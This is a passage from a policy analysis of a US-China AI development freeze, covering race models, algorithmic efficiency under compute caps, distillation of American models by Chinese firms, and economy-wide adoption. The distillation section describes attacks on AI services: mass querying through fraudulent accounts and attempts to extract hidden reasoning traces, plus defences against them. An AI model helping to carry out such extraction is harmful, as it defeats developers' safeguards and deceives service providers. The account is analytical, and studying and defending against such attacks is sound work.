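In the game, a country loses its position once its rival passes the frozen frontier, even if that country would still finish first. When Gan has the follower break out on the first day and the leader wait out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. A breakout would then hurt the United States only if China could use a temporary lead decisively, for example militarily. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, chips preserve the American advantage in the main example, even against undetected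 cheating.

The model also starts in the future, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. That starting point is based on fully automated software engineering, for which median forecasts within the AI Futures Project range from 2027 to 2030. The lag and catch-up time, however, are estimates for 2026. If a freeze began sooner, when research was slower and AI helped less with it, the gap could change differently.

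### Other models of the race

Much of the formal work on AI races concerns safety and barely covers catching up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another paper by Gan, cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Models that do address a pause give different results for what the leader loses by pausing.

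*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is the most pessimistic. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure at once. Gan's leader also becomes less secure at once, because its lead starts shrinking on the first day, but it does not fall behind for a year. The main difference between the two models is whether a smaller lead already counts as a loss.

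In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result about the lead. They model two firms and think their findings might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm develops AI at a speed it chooses between zero and one, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

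In their model, the leader loses its lead by holding back. The trailing firm always runs at full speed, while the leader at some point either pauses or moves only as fast as safety improves. Once the two are level and safety has caught up, they advance together at speed g. The leader accepts losing its lead because its rival will then slow down too. If it expects the rival to keep racing after drawing level, it has no reason to wait. In one numerical example of that case, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448.

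Whether restraint or racing can last depends on the risk of disaster from racing, expressed here as a constant rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint cannot last. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but unconditional racing cannot. Between the two, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0.

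*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and uncertainty about the technology can leave even the frontrunner unsure of winning.

Sources agree more about monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that hides its progress for L months builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, so at intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if L is short enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that continuing after a rival has stopped gains little if detection is fast. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to treaties and concludes that the most stable agreement gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance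 of winning. Terms that are easy to abandon could therefore be fairly stable, since the other side can abandon them just as quickly.

The country that is behind may be more likely to break a freeze. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing were more inclined to choose the fast, unsafe option. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game, but a freeze that locked in the American lead would keep China in the losing position for years.

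The two models give different results when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can then last no matter how long progress stays hidden, whereas in Gan's game extreme danger can make an agreement impossible, because nobody would dare to respond to a breakout. The models make different assumptions about the risk of cheating alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm racing alone is as likely to cause a disaster as two racing together, so fear for its own survival holds it back. Gan assumes that a lone breakout is less dangerous than a race and that the cheat wins the whole prize if it succeeds. If Beijing and Washington both believed that a secret project could destroy the country running it, a freeze would need much less monitoring than Gan's example suggests.

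## Algorithmic efficiency under a cap on training compute

A training-only freeze limits how many calculations developers can use to train a model, but they can still find ways to get more capability from each calculation. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability gained per unit of compute, and multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute. If a new method does with 10 units of compute what used to take 60, a laboratory with 10 units and the new method matches one with 60 units and the old method.

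Without a freeze, training compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about 4x a year and the growth of effective compute, which combines the two, at a conservative 10x or so. A cap would stop only the growth in training compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving even if the limit is below the amount of compute companies commonly use today.

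On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper estimates that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, so a cap would cut the pace by a little under half. The range for that estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the cut could be as large as about 80% or as small as about 10%.

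### How fast efficiency grows

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The paper took a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of its training data, and fitted it to models from 2012 to 2023. The formula lets effective size and effective data grow exponentially over time, and the best-fitting growth rates give the gain in efficiency. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the paper's researchers calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that it could have inflated the estimate considerably.

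Ho and Denain's group used a different method and got 6x. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. This showed how much capability extra compute buys. They then credited better methods with whatever progress at the frontier compute could not explain. In their equation,

C = k ln F + b

The training compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year. Better methods raised capability by 0.297 a year at constant compute, while multiplying compute by e raised it by 0.168 on average, which gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168). But the 0.168 estimate comes from only twelve models. Estimating it from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

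The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. The paper sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by test score and tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had yet reached each score. That amount fell by 16x a year at the median score and by about 60x in a weighted average. The results were erratic, with a rate of almost 30,000x for one score. Critics added that developers tune newer models more closely to tests, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need less training compute partly because they use more compute afterwards. MIRI's analyst expected a rate of 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2x and 200x.

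These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a result that someone has already achieved. Progress at the frontier is how much the best models would improve through better methods alone. Catching up is usually easier, because the follower knows the result is possible, may have learned how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, while MIRI included them. The higher figures are therefore a better guide to the progress of a Chinese company approaching today's best American model, and the lower figures to that of an American company trying to surpass it.

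DeepSeek's V4 Pro fits the faster rate. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which is eight months older, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly ten times as much compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. A tenfold reduction in eight months is about 30x a year. But the compute figures are rough, and copying may account for some of the reduction.

### Closing a tenfold gap

Suppose the leader stops all work on better models, and the follower has a tenth of the effective compute that went into the leader's best model. The follower cannot increase the size of its training runs, but better methods multiply its effective compute by a factor of g each year. It catches up after ln 10 / ln g years.

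| Growth in efficiency each year | Source of the rate | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 |
| 10x | Best guess in Epoch AI's article | 1.0 |
| 16x | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 0.8 |
| 60x | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 0.6 |

A tenfold gap is close to the actual gap between the two countries. At Ho and colleagues' average value of k, it equals about 0.39 units of capability, or eight months of progress at the recent pace, and Epoch's index put China about eight months behind in December 2025. If efficiency grows 6x a year, the follower needs almost twice that long to close the gap because its compute is not growing. If its training runs also doubled in size each year, 3x growth in efficiency would become 6x growth in effective compute, and the catch-up time would fall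 from 2.1 years to 1.3.

Under a training-only freeze, though, the leader's researchers would keep working too. If both countries' methods improved at the same rate and their training compute stayed fixed, both countries' models would improve, but the follower would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

If the follower's efficiency grew 16x a year and the leader's grew 6x, the follower would catch up in about 2.3 years. It would probably take longer, because a follower has less left to imitate as it nears the frontier.

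### The level of the cap

Whether the leader could keep training with more compute than the follower, as assumed so far, depends on the level of the cap.

If training compute were capped at the level of the largest American run, Chinese companies could still improve their models through larger runs and better methods, while American companies could improve theirs only through better methods.

Developers in both countries could train models up to a cap of about 10²⁵ operations, roughly what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. The larger American chip stock would then give no advantage in training, and new models would differ only in the methods used to build them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need for a given capability differs by as much as 61-fold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, that difference equals about 2.3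 years of progress. But the comparison is between companies, and it does not establish that American methods are better than Chinese ones. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so it is hard to tell whether the best American models lead because of better methods or larger training runs. Chinese engineers have had to use chips sparingly for years, so they might even do better under a cap at this level.

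A very low cap would protect the existing lead for longer. Suppose it allowed only a hundredth of the compute used to train the leader's best model. If methods were equally good in both countries, neither could train a new model as good as that one until efficiency had improved a hundredfold. This would take 4.2 years if efficiency improved 3x a year, 2.6 years at 6x and 1.1 years at 60x. Until then, the leader would still have the best model. MIRI's draft treaty would set the cap at 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the compute used to train V4 Pro.

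The rules would also have to cover further training of existing models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the extra training behind early reasoning models improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. If a low cap applied only to models trained from scratch, both countries could keep improving the ones they already had, and the United States would start with the better ones.

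### What extra chips would still buy

American companies could still use their surplus chips to run more AI. They could serve more customers, put more AI systems to work on research, and let models work longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that letting models work longer improves their answers.

More chips also allow more experiments, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Under a training-only freeze, each experiment would have to stay below the cap, but a country could run as many as its chips allowed. On Gan's assumption about returns to compute, a nine-to-one advantage would make American research three times as fast. If American methods then improved by 6x a year, China's own research would improve its methods by about 1.8x, and American efficiency relative to China's would more than triple each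 year. Unless its methods leaked, the United States could widen its lead in models without training larger ones.

This result holds only if chips are what limits research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace compute and reached opposite conclusions with two models. In the first, labour is a good substitute, so China could make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers or with AI systems that do research. The second accounts for the continuing growth of frontier experiments, and in it labour can barely substitute for compute. But a cap would stop that growth, so it might make China's shortage of chips less of a handicap.

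*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. American companies have more of both than Chinese companies do.

### Whether better methods need large runs

If progress in methods depends on ever larger training runs, a cap would slow it too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. The innovations they removed one at a time mostly reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Together with the change of basic design described below, those innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted a factor of 21.7. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a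 total efficiency gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher standard, which took larger runs. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 gives a saving of about 350 times. A second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, also saves more in larger runs. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

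Efficiency therefore seemed to grow quickly partly because training runs were growing. A developer that switched to transformers in 2017 and then kept enlarging its models would have gained efficiency relative to the old design every year, even if nobody had invented anything else. A cap would stop training runs from growing at companies already at the limit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total efficiency gain at 2.1x a year while runs were growing, so the gain would presumably be smaller if their size were fixed.

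A cap on training compute would hurt the leader more than the follower, because it would take away the leader's main source of progress and leave the follower with most of its own. If the cap were set at the largest American run, Chinese companies below it could still enlarge their models and gain the efficiency that comes with size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that more compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, while the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000x.

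The experiments were very small, though. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or later stages of training. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most efficiency gains, and notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If that continued under a cap, the cap would slow the leader less.

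Large runs could also matter for discovering new methods, though many past methods needed far less compute than a frontier run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips, and DeepSeek used more than 200,000 times as much compute to train V4 Pro.

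Barnett concludes that caps on compute would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries either. The total number of operations needed to develop an innovation is rising by about 2.5x a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would still allow this, especially since Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper, while a training cap applies to each run.

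The count leaves out failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret and much of the later testing on large models. That testing can be essential. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, discarding a method whose benefits appear only in large runs. Confirming a new method may therefore take much more compute than inventing it. Under a cap, researchers could test methods only up to the permitted size, so they could not be sure that a method would work in the larger runs after a freeze.

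### Banning the research

A full freeze would also ban research aimed at more capable models. If both countries obeyed, neither could close or widen the gap through better methods. The research ban would also keep the limits on compute effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that as methods improve, governments must keep lowering the training limit to block the same capability, and that small clusters they don't monitor eventually become enough to reach it. Suppose inspectors began by monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100s. If training became 3x more efficient each year, they would have to monitor single chips after two and a half years to maintain the same protection. At 60x a year, they would have to do so after eight months.

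Progress may also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Another jump of that size could make a monitoring threshold obsolete with little warning.

A research ban would be much harder to check than a cap on training. A large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while researchers could have developed half of the innovations in Barnett's list using a machine with eight chips. Much of the forbidden work would also resemble permitted work. Companies would still want to make existing models cheaper to run, and faster ways of doing the same mathematics can also help with training.

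Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people as well as machines. MIRI's proposal relies on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes monitoring them more manageable. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

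That check works only if a country uses what it has discovered. A government could store its discoveries until the freeze ended or it chose to break it. If secret research tripled training efficiency each year, three years of it would multiply the country's effective compute by 27 without any new chips. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because a laboratory that had avoided large training runs to escape detection would not know which of its methods worked at full scale.

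## Distillation from frontier models

A country that is behind can also improve through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. The more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the more an American slowdown would slow China too. China could keep advancing with no American model to learn from if it depends on distillation only a little.

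### From teacher to student

The student has usually already been pre-trained, so it can process language and code and recall many facts. The developer writes questions in the area it wants to improve, sends them to the teacher, records the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each question more probable, a step called supervised fine-tuning. With enough varied examples, the student learns habits that it also applies to new questions, such as splitting a programming task into steps.

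A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The teacher writes the tasks or grades the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade attempts.

Fine-tuning can work with little data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to fine-tune a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

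The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes while working towards an answer. They can contain information that the answer leaves out, so American companies hide them or show only summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a controlled study in which OpenAI trained copies of the same student on coding and defensive security tasks, using either what customers normally see or the teacher's exact traces. The students trained on exact traces did better, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

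Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that developers can use distillation only as part of a larger training process, to speed up or skip certain phases. Distillation does not give the student model the teacher's weights, design or training recipe. Toner contrasts it with stealing the weights, which would hand over a finished model at once. Anthropic warns that student models are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

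The teacher model's ability tends to limit the student model's, because fine-tuning trains the student to imitate the teacher. If the teacher always gets a problem wrong, the student has no correct answer to copy.

The limit is looser where answers are easy to check. If the teacher solves a certain programming problem 30% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one working program 97% of the time. A developer who runs all ten and keeps the ones that work can train a student to be more reliable than its teacher. A developer can also combine the strengths of several teachers. But if no teacher ever solves the problem, the student has to find the solution itself through reinforcement learning, and its developer is doing original work on its own chips.

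### What the accusers have published

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives much larger counts.

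| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun in a joint advisory. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi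 K3.

Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges in its own records, so the totals are the most reliable part of its case. It inferred who was behind them from network addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies. It inferred the purpose from the requests, which were repetitive and concentrated on skills worth copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the logs.

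The counts also include some traffic used to serve customers. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The companies could also have saved Claude's answers for training.

Chinese developers have openly reported using American models' outputs in published research, so the evidence does not rest only on their accusers' claims. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models, according to The Straits Times. These papers concern smaller or specialised models.

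The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Chinese officials who met American counterparts in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The advisory said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing the government of directing them.

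### How much of Chinese progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner doubts that distillation is the primary factor and considers several others at least as important.

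The number of exchanges measures how hard companies tried to copy, which can be very different from how much they gained. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 1,500 words, they would total about 230 billion words, while pre-training uses many trillions. Alibaba must therefore have obtained most of its training data elsewhere. The copied data could still have been important, because fine-tuning data can matter far more per word, as the Shanghai project's few thousand examples suggest.

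Another argument that distillation explains little of China's progress is that a developer must build a strong base model before it can copy a better one. Anthropic itself says that companies need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. It also describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories working to reach the frontier. Developers in many other countries can legally buy access to American models, so if copying were enough, more of them would presumably be close to the frontier. mtslive, in *America First*, adds that American laboratories have adopted techniques that Chinese ones pioneered.

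The agencies say DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. If so, DeepSeek's R1 model cost more than the figure suggests, but this does not establish how good the model would have been without that data. OpenAI made a similar claim about R1 early in 2025 without public evidence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, observed that OpenAI's claim, if true, cast doubt on whether Chinese laboratories could build leading models from scratch.

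A good experiment would train two copies of one base model with the same amount of compute, one on outputs from American models and the other on the best substitute the developer could get, such as answers from human experts or from the developer's own strongest model. The difference in their abilities would measure how much copying contributes. OpenAI's controlled study compared two kinds of copying, so it doesn't measure this. If good substitutes exist, distillation could be very common in China and still explain little of the country's AI progress, because companies that lost access to American models would switch to something nearly as useful.

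Kimi K3's release in July prompted attempts to estimate the share anyway. mtslive cites a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, and argues that if it is roughly right, slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. But mtslive doesn't know how confident Leech would be in the estimate, and calls the argument speculation without much empirical grounding. The post proposes a new statistic, the proportion of any foreign release that depends on the public capabilities of American models.

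Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data taken from Claude by 90% to 99%. This reduction could test whether distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. If it is, Chinese models trained after October 2026 should fall clearly further behind.

The test is inconclusive so far. The lag does seem to have grown, but the US also tightened access to chips that autumn, and Chinese companies may have switched to distilling a different model. Unnamed sources told The Information that Moonshot and DeepSeek turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic made Claude harder to copy, though IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published technical records confirming this.

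On this evidence, Toner's position is more convincing than the advisory's. Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies appreciably, especially in coding and in tasks where a model uses tools, but no public evidence shows that it is the core of their progress.

### Copying during a freeze

A training-only freeze would barely restrict distillation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fine-tuning a model with 72 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model in the Shanghai project, on all 151 million exchanges, or roughly 300 billion tokens, would therefore take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Even under the strict limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, a company would have to leave out only about a quarter of the exchanges. If inspectors also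 counted the compute used to train the base model, the fine-tuning would add only about 1% to the compute DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

A freeze would also give China more time to copy, because the best available American model would stay the same for years. MiniMax, by contrast, had to switch teacher models as soon as a better Claude appeared. Copying could therefore narrow the gap under any mutual freeze that allowed it. The gains would shrink as the student approached the teacher, and apart from modest gains from checking answers or combining teachers, copying could not put China ahead. To overtake the United States, China would need its own research, which a training-only freeze permits and a full freeze forbids.

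American models can also help with that research. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study model design. Such help can take Chinese labs past the level of the American model, because researchers can use a model to invent methods that its developers never found. A frozen American model could therefore help China overtake the United States under a training-only freeze or an American slowdown.

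A freeze meant to keep each country at its current level would have to ban copying from the other country's models. Such a ban would be hard to define, let alone enforce. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. If the United States could not enforce the ban, the freeze would protect less of the American lead than its terms provided for.

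If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese labs would no longer have steadily improving American models to learn from. mtslive concludes that slowing American models might therefore slow progress globally without a treaty, and ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion. In Gan's model, how far the United States can slow without being overtaken depends on the share of China's progress that comes from American work. If China has been keeping pace and that share is only 30%, the United States must maintain at least 70% of its old speed.

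Distillation is only part of that share, which also includes papers, staff and products. The share could fall once a slowdown began. In their 2024 paper, the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Chinese companies that ran out of American progress to copy would have a strong reason to move people and chips into their own research. They would still slow down at first, but a government planning a long slowdown shouldn't assume the effect would last.

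### Withholding models from the public

American companies could block most copying by withholding their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Rivals could not collect answers from those models, though they could still try to steal the weights. mtslive suggests that American companies could coordinate to release new abilities more slowly while continuing to make progress internally, which might preserve their lead. Freezing only releases would do little about the dangers of developing very capable systems, which are the usual reason for wanting a freeze.

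Withholding a model to prevent copying has a high commercial cost because paying customers use the same service as the companies that copy it. Under a freeze, that cost would last longer. A company that withholds a model today can expect to sell a better one within months, but if development stopped, the withheld model might be its best for years. Customers who could not buy it might turn to Chinese open-weight models, which would then be closer to the best available.

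Companies have instead tried to hide a model's reasoning while still selling its answers. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from an earlier exchange succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies lose less revenue this way than by withholding a model, but anyone trying to copy the model can still train on the visible answers.

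O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, before it does something destructive. Hiding the reasoning from rivals may therefore make the models harder for users to supervise.

Blocking suspicious customers can also hurt legitimate ones. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applied to individual requests, a service with a million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to a thousand of them. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an innocent customer caught this way would get worse answers and have no way to know.

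Toner warned in April that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert effort from more serious threats, such as the theft of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for the government's investigation, but Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July that defended distillation as an essential technique and opposed sweeping restrictions. If Chinese laboratories did move to OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its defences, one company can do little to prevent distillation on its own. Any company that kept selling a comparable model would take the customers that the others had turned away, and Chinese developers could distil its model instead.

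## Adoption across the economy as a separate source of advantage

A country with better models than its rival can still benefit less from AI. Adoption would continue however a freeze were designed. If national power depends more on using AI widely than on having the best model, the balance between the United States and China could therefore shift even if the gap between their models stayed the same.

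In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case that using a technology matters more than inventing it. The book compares the industrial revolutions of the past 250 years.

### Invention and use

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. Firms gain little from one at first, because they need supporting inventions and engineers who can adapt it to a particular factory or office. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce those engineers "skill infrastructure". Where it is broad, productivity eventually rises across the economy, and sustained growth pays for military and political influence. The productivity gains can take decades to arrive. In the South China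 Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo, partly because steam turbines had to come first.

Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the older "leading sector" account, that great powers have become dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries. The standard example is Germany's chemical industry in the late 19th century. Ding replies that the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. According to a review on his publisher's page, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

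Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s is a good test because the two accounts predict different results. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so on the leading-sector account Japan should have taken over economic leadership. It came fairly close in the early 1990s, when its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%, but then it fell back. Ding argues that computers spread faster and further through the American economy, helped by computer science degrees that trained many software engineers. Japanese service firms never computerised deeply enough to raise national productivity. The American gains arrived in the 1990s, a few years after the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

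In a published roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang doubts that computers explain much about Japan. He notes that its population was far smaller than America's and that its governments put off economic reform for thirty years. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China, with total output at about 65% of the American level, is further behind than Japan was at its peak. That defends his measure of power but doesn't rule out Kang's other causes. Japan's case shows that leading in new industries was not enough to overtake the United States, but it is weaker evidence that slow adoption was the reason.

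Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He adds that politicians have little reason to prepare for effects that arrive decades later. Ding points to attempts to identify such technologies early by looking at the range of patents that mention them.

Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, raise a question that bears more directly on a freeze. They ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems can do the engineering needed to bring AI into a business, a country needs fewer engineers to adopt it, and adoption could take five years instead of forty.

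### Adoption in the two countries

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its "AI Plus" guideline for AI adoption in August 2025. CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the guideline as covering virtually every industry and part of society until 2035. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the guideline aims for "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

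A separate manufacturing plan followed in December 2025. It calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher who studies China's adoption strategy, says the government has set goals for individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles (*Q&A with Hao Chen*, Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia).

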